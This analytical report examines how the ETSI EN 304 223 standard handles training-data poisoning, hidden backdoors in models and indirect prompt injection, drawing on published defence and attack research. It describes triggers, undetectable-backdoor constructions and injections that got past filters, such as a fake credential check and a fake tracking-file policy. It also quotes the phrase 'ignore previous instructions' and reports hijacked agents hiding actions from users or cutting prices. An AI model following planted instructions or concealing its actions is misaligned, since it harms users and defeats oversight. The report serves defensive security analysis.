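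Filtering is difficult because so few poisoned documents are needed. If an attacker gets 5,000 into a crawl and a filter removes 95% of them, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost every poisoned document. They also found that poison written as ordinary prose was more effective than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could spot more easily.

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for datasets of images and captions that looks for patterns shared by groups of examples, and reports that it suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations. Its stated weaknesses include vulnerability to adaptive attacks and the removal of harmless examples from clean datasets. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) instead describes training a model during instruction tuning to neutralise backdoors whose triggers are unknown. A Developer cannot tell from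 either result how much poisoned data would remain in a crawl of the whole web.

A provenance record can also help before training. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages that let anyone post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added comments. Both methods need the kind of detail that provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends, although ETSI presents it only as a way to investigate reported attacks. The methods are untested, but a Developer that already keeps the record could try them with little extra work.

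Once the model is running, monitoring works best against poison that does general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how ordinary performance declines as the poisoned share of the training data grows. They compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on clean text and found that the relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

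Δ ≈ Cε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Larger models were more sensitive. But an ordinary performance test may not reveal the tiny shares of poison that can plant a backdoor. Even with 0.1% poison, the largest models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. An operator that analyses its logs, as 5.4.2-2 recommends, would see nothing unusual until somebody used the trigger.

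### A poisoned domain reported a year after training

Suppose a Developer crawls the web during 2025 and finishes training a language model in January 2026. In January 2027 a security researcher reports that someone bought the expired domain of a gardening forum on 1 June 2025 and filled it with poisoned pages. The Developer has recorded the address and download time of every page, as 5.2.4-2.1 recommends.

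The Developer searches its provenance record and finds 1,800 pages from the forum. The crawler fetched 1,500 of them before 1 June, under the old owner, so only the other 300 are suspect. If the Developer has also documented how it used the data, as 5.2.4-2 requires, it can list the models that might be affected. A Developer that had recorded only "public web pages, 2025" would have met at least a lenient reading of the requirement, but could not tell from its records whether it had ever crawled the forum.

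Even a complete record of addresses and times does not show what the pages contained, and the attacker may have changed them since. To read the pages as they were when it downloaded them, the Developer needs its own stored copies, which 5.2.4-2.1 does not mention. If it kept only hashes, it can still check whether a copy supplied by the researcher matches what it downloaded. It also has to find out whether the 300 pages passed its filters, because the model may not have been trained on everything the Developer downloaded.

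The record also does not show whether the model learned anything from them. Three hundred is more than 250, but the threshold varies from about 50 examples to many thousands of documents, so the comparison is weak evidence. A search that found nothing would not be conclusive either, because the attacker might have put the same text on other domains. Stored copies would help most, because they might reveal the trigger and give the Developer something specific to test. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison, but a Developer that has discarded the data loses much of this advantage.

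If the Developer decides that the model is unsafe, going back to an earlier version may be difficult. Developers save copies of a model during training, but they usually shuffle the data. If 300 pages were poisoned, the first would appear on average after about 0.3% of the training run, and any copy saved before then would be almost untrained. The realistic choice is an older model trained on different data. A System Operator could switch to one if its supplier still offered it, but would depend on the Developer to check that the older model's data did not include the same pages. Recovery is simpler if the poisoned data entered during fine-tuning, because the Developer can return to the model as it was before that stage.

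Retraining without the 300 pages is the most thorough remedy and the most expensive. For a model the size of the largest in Souly and colleagues' study, the developer would have to process about 260 billion tokens again, then repeat all the later training and testing. Customers who had fine-tuned the old model would also have to repeat their work. The new model might still not be clean. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that retraining is not a gold standard when some of the manipulated data remains unidentified, as it would if the attacker owned a second domain.

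Researchers have tried to avoid this cost with machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular data, but it is not yet a dependable remedy for poisoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term, cites tests in which unlearning often failed to remove the effects of poison even when the researchers knew every poisoned sample. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, existing methods get rapidly worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. The owner of a single reported domain cannot know what percentage of that data it has found.

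EN 304 223 leaves the choice between these remedies to the Developer. System Operators must pass on to End-users any warning the Developer gives them under 5.1.3-2. Under 5.4.1-1, Developers must provide security updates "where possible", and 5.4.1-1.1 requires contingency plans for cases where they cannot. No provision sets a level of suspicion at which a Developer must withdraw or retrain a model. A Developer could probably conform by keeping the model in service while warning its customers and restricting what the model may do.

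## Requirements against hidden functions inside a model

An organisation that downloads a finished model usually gets only files containing billions of numbers, with no training data to search. EN 304 223 barely covers functions that someone may have hidden in those numbers. It never uses the word "backdoor", and it uses the term "model obfuscation" only in the introduction, without defining it.

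### What "model obfuscation" means

Readers have understood the term in two ways. The professional services firm Deloitte, summarising the UK Code, explains it as complexity that makes a model's inner workings hard to understand, so vulnerabilities can go undetected. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary from a software architecture project, defines it as "Hiding malicious functionality within AI models". Only arc42's definition requires an attacker, since the complexity Deloitte describes is present in every large neural network, including those built by honest developers.

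ETSI's other documents do not settle what "model obfuscation" means. TS 104 050, published as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), defines seven terms in its terms clause, including "cognition" and "predicate", but not this one. It also borrows terms from ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), which classes explainability as a design challenge and backdoors as a type of attack, and uses "obfuscation" in a heading about malware. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists backdoors and model tampering among common threats without defining either, and ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the list.

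Concealment is the better reading of "model obfuscation" in the introduction, because the risks listed on either side of it, data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, are attacks, and programmers use "obfuscation" for making code hard to read on purpose. The opacity reading has some support too, since the introduction presents model obfuscation as one of AI's "distinct differences compared to traditional software". The two are connected, because a hidden function is hard to find when nobody can read the model.

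Which provisions matter depends on whether the risk is opacity or concealment. If it is opacity, the closest match is 5.1.4-2, which recommends that Developers make outputs easy for people to assess, for example by making them explainable. This does little against a backdoor, because an explanation of an ordinary answer does not reveal a trigger that was absent from the prompt. If the risk is concealment, the relevant provisions are those on suppliers, files and testing.

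The ETSI (2025) ontology lists the "backdoor or trojan", a concealed function, among attacks that make a model learn the wrong thing. ETSI notes that the model's overall performance stays consistent. The attacker may have tampered with the data, the model or the training code.

### Unused capabilities

Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires Developers to manage the risks of "superfluous functionalities", such as the image input of a model that an application uses only for text. These are easily confused with hidden functions, but the supplier normally advertises them and the Developer can switch them off. For example, ETSI suggests blocking a text chatbot's speech features, or offering a few fixed voices instead of voice cloning.

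Switching off a capability can disable a backdoor by accident. If the trigger is a pattern in an image and the application accepts no images, nobody can activate the backdoor, but a trigger made of ordinary words would still work.

### What a hash proves

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers to publish a cryptographic hash for each part of a model that they share with others. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file into a code of 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code, and no one knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. Recipients can therefore check that a downloaded file is the one the Developer published by computing its hash and comparing it with the published hash.

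Suppose a supplier sells a model that screens loan applications. Before release, one of its engineers trains the model to approve any application containing the phrase "harbour view terrace". The supplier, unaware of this, computes the hash of the finished file and publishes it. A bank could then receive any of three files:

| File the bank receives | Matches the published hash? | Has the engineer's backdoor? |
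|---|---|---|
| The supplier's release | Yes | Yes |
| The release, after an outsider alters it on the download site | No | Probably |
| A clean copy saved before the engineer's change | No | No |

The check works as intended in all three cases because it identifies the file that the supplier released, but it therefore accepts the backdoored release and rejects the clean copy. A hash can show that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not whether the file was harmless then.

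ETSI says in 5.2.4-1.2 that hashes let recipients verify a component's "authenticity", but a hash alone is not enough, because an intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash. For a small organisation releasing an open model, ETSI suggests publishing the hash on the model hub, the organisation's website and its code repository, so that an intruder would have to change all three. The provision does not require recipients to compare the hashes. That duty has to come from 5.2.1-2, which requires organisations to have processes and tools to authenticate their assets.

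### Signatures and bills of materials

A digital signature lets recipients detect when an intruder has replaced both the model's files and the hashes on the download page. The developer signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files with a private key, and recipients check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key cannot sign a new list as the developer.

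Model signing became practical for ordinary developers in April 2025, when the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software. The software can use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log, so a developer does not have to keep a signing key secret for years. The chip maker NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue the same year. EN 304 223, published in December 2025, requires hashes but not signatures. In the loan example, a signature would have made no difference because the supplier would have signed the backdoored file in good faith.

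A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the libraries and other components in a program. A machine learning version (ML BOM) adds models, datasets, parameters and training configurations. An ML BOM is mainly useful against hidden functions after somebody reports one. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, a company with complete ML BOMs can search them for every product it has built on that model.

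Machine learning bills of materials (ML BOMs) were not yet routine in 2025. Sotiropoulos called them "an emerging field" in January, and ETSI kept the phrase in May, advising organisations to rely on file checksums and their own records until scanning tools appeared. Formats for ML BOMs already existed, as CycloneDX has supported machine learning models since 2023 and its rival SPDX since 2024. ETSI's guide suggests that a small developer publish a signed ML BOM in CycloneDX, but ETSI's standard has no provision on ML BOMs. Its only reference to bills of materials is to CISA's page on software bills of materials, so an ML BOM is optional for anyone claiming conformity in 2026. Even a complete ML BOM depends on the supplier's honesty, and an attacker who has planted a backdoor is unlikely to list the poisoned dataset.

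### Models without documentation

Provision 5.2.3-2 allows System Operators to use a model that is "not well-documented or secured" if they can justify the choice in writing. Provision 5.2.3-2.1 then requires a risk assessment and mitigating controls, and 5.2.3-2.2 requires the operator to share the documentation with End-users.

ETSI illustrates this with a company that sells fraud detection. The company finds a model on a public hub, and the model produces fewer false alarms than any rival. The model has no documentation, and its developer cannot supply more details. The company justifies using it by comparing it with other models, because few false alarms are a selling point. It then scans the file, tests the model with inputs designed to fool it, tries it first on low-risk cases with extra monitoring, and hires former members of the team that built it to help with testing. It also tells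 the customers in the trial what it has done.

Several of those precautions are sensible, but the justification is weak. An attacker who wanted fraud detection companies to adopt a backdoored model would upload this kind of file, with excellent results and no history. The comparison measures ordinary performance, which a backdoor does not affect. A trial on low-risk cases would reveal the backdoor only if one of them happened to contain a trigger, and the attacker has good reason not to use one until the trial is over.

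The file scan in this example looks for hidden program code. Some model formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, and ETSI calls the abuse of this a serialization attack. Scanners can look for such code as they would in other software, and formats that store only numbers avoid most of the problem. A clean scan does not show whether the model has hidden behaviour stored in its parameters.

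A careful attacker can also avoid triggering provision 5.2.3-2 by supplying a model that is well documented and appears secure, although 5.1.2-4 still requires a risk assessment for any external component.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Provision 5.2.3-3 requires Developers and System Operators to repeat the evaluations of any released model that they plan to use. If a supplier reports 91% on a test and the buyer gets 74%, the buyer may have the wrong file or a damaged one, or the supplier may have exaggerated the result. ETSI gives performance degradation, bias, inaccuracies and security vulnerabilities as the reasons for the provision. ETSI's guide also allows a company building a chatbot on someone else's model to consult external evaluations instead of running independent tests. That seems looser than the requirement, because the company would not have to repeat the evaluations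 itself.

Repeating a test is a poor way to find a trigger. If the trigger is one sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible sequences. A tester who tried a million at random would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of finding it. Real triggers may be easier to guess, because attackers often choose natural phrases and some backdoors respond to part of a trigger. But standard tests do not search for triggers, and the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored about as well on them as a clean model.

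The buyer also has to test the exact version it will run. Many people download compressed copies of models, which store each parameter with fewer digits so that they fit on cheaper hardware. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built models that behaved well at full precision and maliciously once a user compressed them. Testing the original would not have revealed the malicious behaviour. Checking the compressed copy against the original's published hash would not help either, because even a harmless compressed copy has a different hash.

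### Backdoors that no test can find

Better testing may not always uncover hidden functions, even in principle. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will reveal. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide on loans.

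Their first construction works for any such model. Let h(x) be the honest model's decision on application x, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The trainer delivers a modified model, g, that first checks whether x contains a valid digital signature, hidden in small details such as the last digits of its numbers:

g(x) = 1 − h(x) if x contains a valid signature, and g(x) = h(x) otherwise.

Only the trainer has the key for making signatures, so only the trainer can produce an application that reverses the decision. A tester who found such an application without the key would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Seeing a few of the trainer's doctored applications would not help anyone make new ones. However, this proof covers a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. Someone who can inspect the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

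The second construction hides a backdoor even from a buyer who has the model's parameters and training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, which is trained by drawing a large set of random numbers and then learning how to weight them. The malicious trainer draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but has a secret pattern. The backdoor stays hidden because telling this distribution from the ordinary one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar result holds for a network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

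These proofs assume that the tester has realistic computing power, that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training, and that the underlying problems are as hard to solve as they appear. The construction that withstands inspection does not cover the large networks behind current chatbots. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended the idea to more general networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), but only where the trainer first scrambles the model with a form of cryptographic obfuscation that is far too slow for a large model today. This research does not show that real attackers use such methods. A backdoor made by ordinary data poisoning lacks this protection and may leave traces.

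The proofs do rule out a general certificate. Suppliers could not demonstrate by testing alone that every model is free of backdoors, which is a reasonable defence of ETSI's decision not to require it.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

The most useful traces of a hidden function are inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers, such as attention weights, which determine how much each token influences the others. Provision 5.4.2-3 recommends but does not require that System Operators and Developers monitor these internal states where this could help them address security threats. Many operators cannot do this. For example, ETSI advises no action for a chatbot that uses another company's model through an API, because the other company runs the model.

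Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) suggests what this monitoring could achieve. The researchers used a model's internal states to predict when a backdoor was about to take effect. Their detector scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But they had planted the backdoors themselves, and warned that backdoors arising in other ways might not be as easy to detect. Such a detector also works only when the trigger arrives, so it can help monitor a running system but cannot rule out backdoors before a model is purchased.

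A scanner has to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described such a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Language models tend to memorise some of their training examples, including poisoned ones, so the scanner first prompts the model in a way that makes it reproduce such examples. It then searches the resulting text for short passages that change the model's attention and output in ways typical of a trigger, and reports those that appear to work as triggers.

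The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced one fixed response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Backdoors with more varied outputs, such as insecure code, were harder to reconstruct. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer with only API access cannot use it.

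The 88% detection rate applies to backdoors that researchers planted for study using known methods. An attacker who has read the paper could try to prevent the model from memorising the poisoned examples, and the detection rate against such an attack might be much lower. A positive result is more informative than a negative one because the scanner produces a candidate trigger that the buyer can test.

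Access to the model also mattered in a 2025 experiment on hidden goals, which, unlike backdoors, need no trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. The experiment covered only one model, but its result is consistent with ETSI's statement in the ontology that detecting misuse is "generally infeasible" for anyone who cannot inspect the model's internals.

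### Disposing of a compromised model

Under Provision 5.5.1-1, a Developer or System Operator that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data must involve the Data Custodians and "securely dispose of these assets", which presumably means the copies left behind. ETSI says this is to stop security problems passing from one AI system to another. For example, if a company replaces a model after discovering a backdoor, someone could still build a later project from an old copy on a shared drive.

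Deletion can also destroy evidence. Researchers may publish a new trigger or a better scanner a year after a company has retired a model, and without the file the company cannot check whether the model was affected. The standard does not address this conflict. A reasonable compromise is to delete working copies, keep one copy in isolated storage for a fixed period, and keep its hash indefinitely. The company also cannot delete copies that other people have already downloaded and adapted.

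### What the buyer of a downloaded model can establish

Suppose a company with 30 employees downloads a model with 8 billion parameters from a public hub to sort customer complaints. In an afternoon it can check the hash and any signature, and scan the files for program code. If all three checks pass, the company knows who published the model, that nobody has altered it since, and that loading it is unlikely to run an obvious malicious program. In a few more days it can test how well the model sorts the company's complaints.

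The model's size, 8 billion parameters, is also within the range on which Microsoft's researchers tested their scanner. If the scanner finds a working trigger, the company should reject the model. If it finds nothing, the model is less likely to contain a crude backdoor with a fixed response. How much less likely depends on how common backdoored models are on the hub, and there is no good estimate of that.

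The company cannot rule out a hidden function in the model, because the company has no training data to inspect and the publisher may not know what an employee or an earlier supplier did. Many models on public hubs are adaptations of other adaptations, so a valid signature may cover only the last adaptation. Every Developer in that chain could fully meet 5.2.4-1.2 and 5.2.3-3 and still pass on a backdoor.

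The company controls what the model can do. If the software around it accepts only the names of 12 complaint folders and discards any other output, a trigger can at worst put a complaint in the wrong folder. To let the same model issue refunds, the company would need much stronger evidence about its origin, and for most downloaded models that evidence does not exist.

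## Requirements against instructions hidden in outside content

A model that an honest supplier trained on clean data can still follow an instruction in an email it was asked to summarise. EN 304 223 has no provision specifically for this attack, called indirect prompt injection, so its requirements for Developers and System Operators come from several general duties. How much those duties can require depends on whether the attack can be stopped completely, which the NCSC thinks is probably impossible.

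### Why the NCSC doubts that a complete fix exists

David C set out the case on 8 December 2025, the day ETSI adopted EN 304 223. The case begins with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack that exploits how software sends commands to databases in the language SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks in an SQL command. Typing a surname brings up the orders under that name, but typing a quotation mark followed by a new command can make the database run that command too, and perhaps export every customer's address.

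Programmers solved this problem with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats the text only as something to look for, so no wording can turn it into a command.

David C's next premise is that current language models do not separate instructions from outside text. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, mark the outside text or try to detect attacks, but all of these methods impose a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

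This argument from how the technology works is not a proof, because the lack of a built-in boundary does not show that training could never produce a reliable one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* overstates the article in reporting that it calls the existing defences "doomed to failure". David C recommends some of them for making attacks harder, and objects only to relying on them as a cure.

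The practical advice rests on an older idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the attacker's text helps determine what the model does. A designer should therefore assume that an injection could do as much as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools.

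If an organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its safeguards, a language model may not be suitable for the task. A recruiter could probably accept an occasional undeserved interview, since a person will meet the candidate anyway. A company whose model pays invoices that arrive by email could lose much more from one mistake.

### Measures that act on the text

The simplest defences change the prompt without changing the model. In spotlighting, the application marks which parts of the prompt are trusted and which come from outside. In prompt sandwiching, it repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the request comes last. Both techniques emphasise the user's task, but the attacker's text remains in the prompt and the model may still act on it.

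Attackers can get round prompt sandwiching by presenting the malicious action as part of the real task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives a successful example. The attacker wrote in the planted text that posting to a company's external channels required a credential check, and listed steps for this fake check that included inviting a new user to the company's Slack workspace. Repeating the user's request does not help if the model treats those steps as necessary to complete it.

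Filters are meant to remove the attacker's words before the model reads them. The simplest kind is a block-list of known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against block-lists because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. An attacker can translate the phrase or avoid mentioning instructions. A block-list also stops harmless text, such as a newsletter that quotes the phrase to explain prompt injection.

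A trained detector, usually a small model that has learned from examples to classify text as safe or unsafe, is more flexible because it can recognise wordings that are on no list. But a malicious instruction may look like ordinary office prose. One that got past a detector made by Protect AI described a new company policy requiring anyone who reschedules a meeting to also delete a temporary tracking file. Nothing in the wording shows that the policy is invented, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block many genuine notes.

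Other detectors rely on information that the attacker is not supposed to have. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text. If the model fails, the text has probably redirected it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text. An attacker who knows about MELON can add a sentence telling the model to ignore the malicious instruction whenever its task is to summarise.

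### Training a model to rank instructions

The most direct answer to the NCSC's second premise is to teach the model the distinction it lacks. Model developers do this with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a prompt. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the application developer's messages, the user's messages and finally the output of tools, such as web pages and emails. During training, model developers give the model prompts in which a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward it for following the higher-ranked text.

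Researchers have also tried to build the separation into the prompt's format. StruQ, for example, puts instructions and data in different sections and trains the model to follow only the instruction section. This resembles a parameterised query but gives weaker protection, because a database cannot execute text passed as a parameter, whereas a model trained with StruQ has only learned a strong tendency not to follow instructions in the data. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their successful attacks on trained defences imitated messages from the system, which suggests that the priority the models gave to text depended partly on how it sounded.

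### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed set of attack texts, often written before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that such tests are a poor measure of how well a defence works against an attacker who can study it first. They attacked 12 published defences, for most of which the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

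The researchers used a loop in which the attacker proposes texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model on its own successes and failures. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

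Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks | 71% |
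| Data Sentinel | Tests with a secret word | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The other two defences, designed to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain forbidden answers, failed as badly. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

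These figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure. They also gave the attacker ample computing power and, in some cases, the detector's confidence scores, which a stranger planting text on a web page would not normally see. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and did not try to measure the resources needed to break it. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The results show that a low score on a fixed test is not evidence that a product can resist a determined attacker.

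### Newer models and stronger attackers

Developers have since reported large improvements, which are the best evidence against the NCSC's pessimism. One starting point is a public competition held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) had called the Gemini 2.5 models the company's most secure family to date.

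OpenAI then built an automated attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), and trained it alongside several defending models. The attacker could change one tool result or a few unimportant files, and earned a reward when the defender followed its instruction. The defender earned a reward for ignoring the instruction and finishing the user's task. As each side improved, the other had to adapt. Nasr and colleagues had written that, in earlier work on image recognition, only this kind of training, which generates new attacks as it proceeds, gave meaningful protection.

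The resulting model, GPT-5.6, resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's own attacks in the same scenarios succeeded. Anthropic reported similar progress in July 2026. According to The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a test by the security company Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

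The same developers also report weaker results. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks in tests that used GPT-Red's strongest attacks or kinds of task left out of training, and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". Results also vary with the setting. According to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface with safeguards on, attackers got through 57.1% of the time by their 200th attempt.

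Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. Zorz also warned that a large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times.

The hardest test so far came from Google DeepMind in November 2026. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to its task, such as getting a model that was booking a tutoring session to record invented blood pressure readings. The agents could query the model up to 320 times.

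Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted in 66 of the 100 scenarios. The other six models, three older Gemini models and three with openly available parameters, resisted in between one and ten. With a limit of 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models, but only 87% of attacks by agents that also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. A developer's reported success rate may therefore go out of date when a better attacking model appears, even if the defended model has not changed.

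The experiment probably made the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers turned off Google's safeguards outside the model and the unrelated tool calls were harmless, which gave a model less reason to be suspicious. In a smaller test with malicious goals, a weaker attacker and Google's safeguards switched on, the attack worked against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. That rate is far lower, but still too high for an assistant that reads thousands of emails from strangers and can act on them.

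The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. The remaining disagreement with the NCSC is about how small the risk can become, and therefore how much authority a model can safely have. On the current evidence, the NCSC's advice still looks right wherever a mistake could be seriously harmful or irreversible, though falling attack rates justify wider use where a mistake would do little harm.

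### What "withstand" can mean

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires Developers and System Operators to build AI systems that withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and AI failures. ETSI cannot have meant that no attack may ever succeed, because it recognises in 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied its controls. Hardly any product that feeds outside text to a language model could meet such a strict requirement.

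A company might instead read "withstand" as a matter of degree, so that a model meets the requirement if it resists most attacks. This works only if the company also states how strong the attacker is and how many attempts the attacker gets. Gemini 4 Argon could score 100%, 87% or 66% depending on those two choices, and 5.1.2-2 specifies neither.

A better reading starts from the fact that ETSI places the duty on the AI system, which includes the software around the model, and lists "AI system failure" among the things the system must survive. On this reading, an organisation has to consider what happens after the model obeys an attacker. A CV-scoring system would pass if a recruiter checks every recommendation before anyone acts on it. An email assistant that can forward any message to any address would fail, even if its model resisted 99 attacks out of 100. This reading fits the NCSC's advice,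 and Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that defences should not depend on hardening the model alone. It makes limits on what the system may do more important than any filter. But ETSI does not state this reading explicitly, and a company that preferred to rely on its model's test scores could defend that choice.

The standard has only a weak equivalent of the NCSC's advice to do without a language model. Provision 5.1.2-1 requires an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system to document the security risks and its strategies for reducing them. An organisation can meet this requirement and still go ahead despite a serious risk.

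### Warnings, logs and changes to prompts

Provision 5.1.3-2 requires Developers to warn System Operators, and through them End-users, about unresolved threats. If no complete defence against prompt injection exists, this duty applies to almost every Developer of a language model. ETSI only recommends that the warning describe the risks in detail, their possible effects and what to do about them, so a sentence in the terms of service saying that the product may be vulnerable to prompt injection would arguably satisfy the duty. A useful warning would tell the user of an email assistant, for instance, that a message from a stranger could influence the assistant's summary of the whole inbox.

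Provision 5.4.2-1 requires System Operators to log system and user actions, partly so that they can investigate incidents. Logs matter because the user may see nothing wrong. In the 2025 competition, an attack normally counted only if the agent's final answer concealed it. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an urgent contract deadline as read, then left it out of the inbox summary it gave the user. A log of tool calls would show that the agent had changed the email's status, but to find out why, the investigator would also need the text the agent had read. David C suggests that operators may need to keep the model's full input and output, which is more than a narrow reading of ETSI's "actions" would require.

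David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. This will catch attackers who experiment on the live product, but not those who practise elsewhere. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office and took messages from customers. GPT-Red first tried many messages in a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents by adding false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The real agent's logs would have contained few, if any, of the failed attempts.

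Provision 5.1.2-3 requires Developers to keep an audit trail that covers how they operate and manage prompts, but 5.2.4-3 only recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works. Suppose a company shortens its chatbot's system prompt in March and deletes the sentence telling the model to treat web pages as reference material. If successful injections increase in April, investigators can find the deletion in the log and examine it as a possible cause. The log would not record the injections themselves, because a web page that passes through the prompt once is not part of the configuration. The case is harder for an agent with long-term memory, because planted text could get it to save a false instruction that may then enter every later prompt. A cautious Developer would log that change.

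### Invisible text in Gemini

Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) describes a flaw that a security researcher found in Google's Gemini assistant and that became public in October 2025. Gemini was open to ASCII smuggling, in which an attacker writes an instruction in special characters that most screens do not display and places it in an email or calendar invitation. The user sees an ordinary message, but when they ask for a summary, Gemini also reads the hidden instruction and might then give sensitive information to a stranger. Google decided not to fix the flaw, dismissing it as social engineering, meaning a trick played on a person, and left users responsible for avoiding it.

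That description fits poorly because social engineering relies on the victim misjudging a message they can see, and here the victim could not have seen the part that mattered. The finding was a demonstration, not a known theft, but criminals have since taken an interest in indirect prompt injection generally. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that they were developing tools for using it against AI agents.

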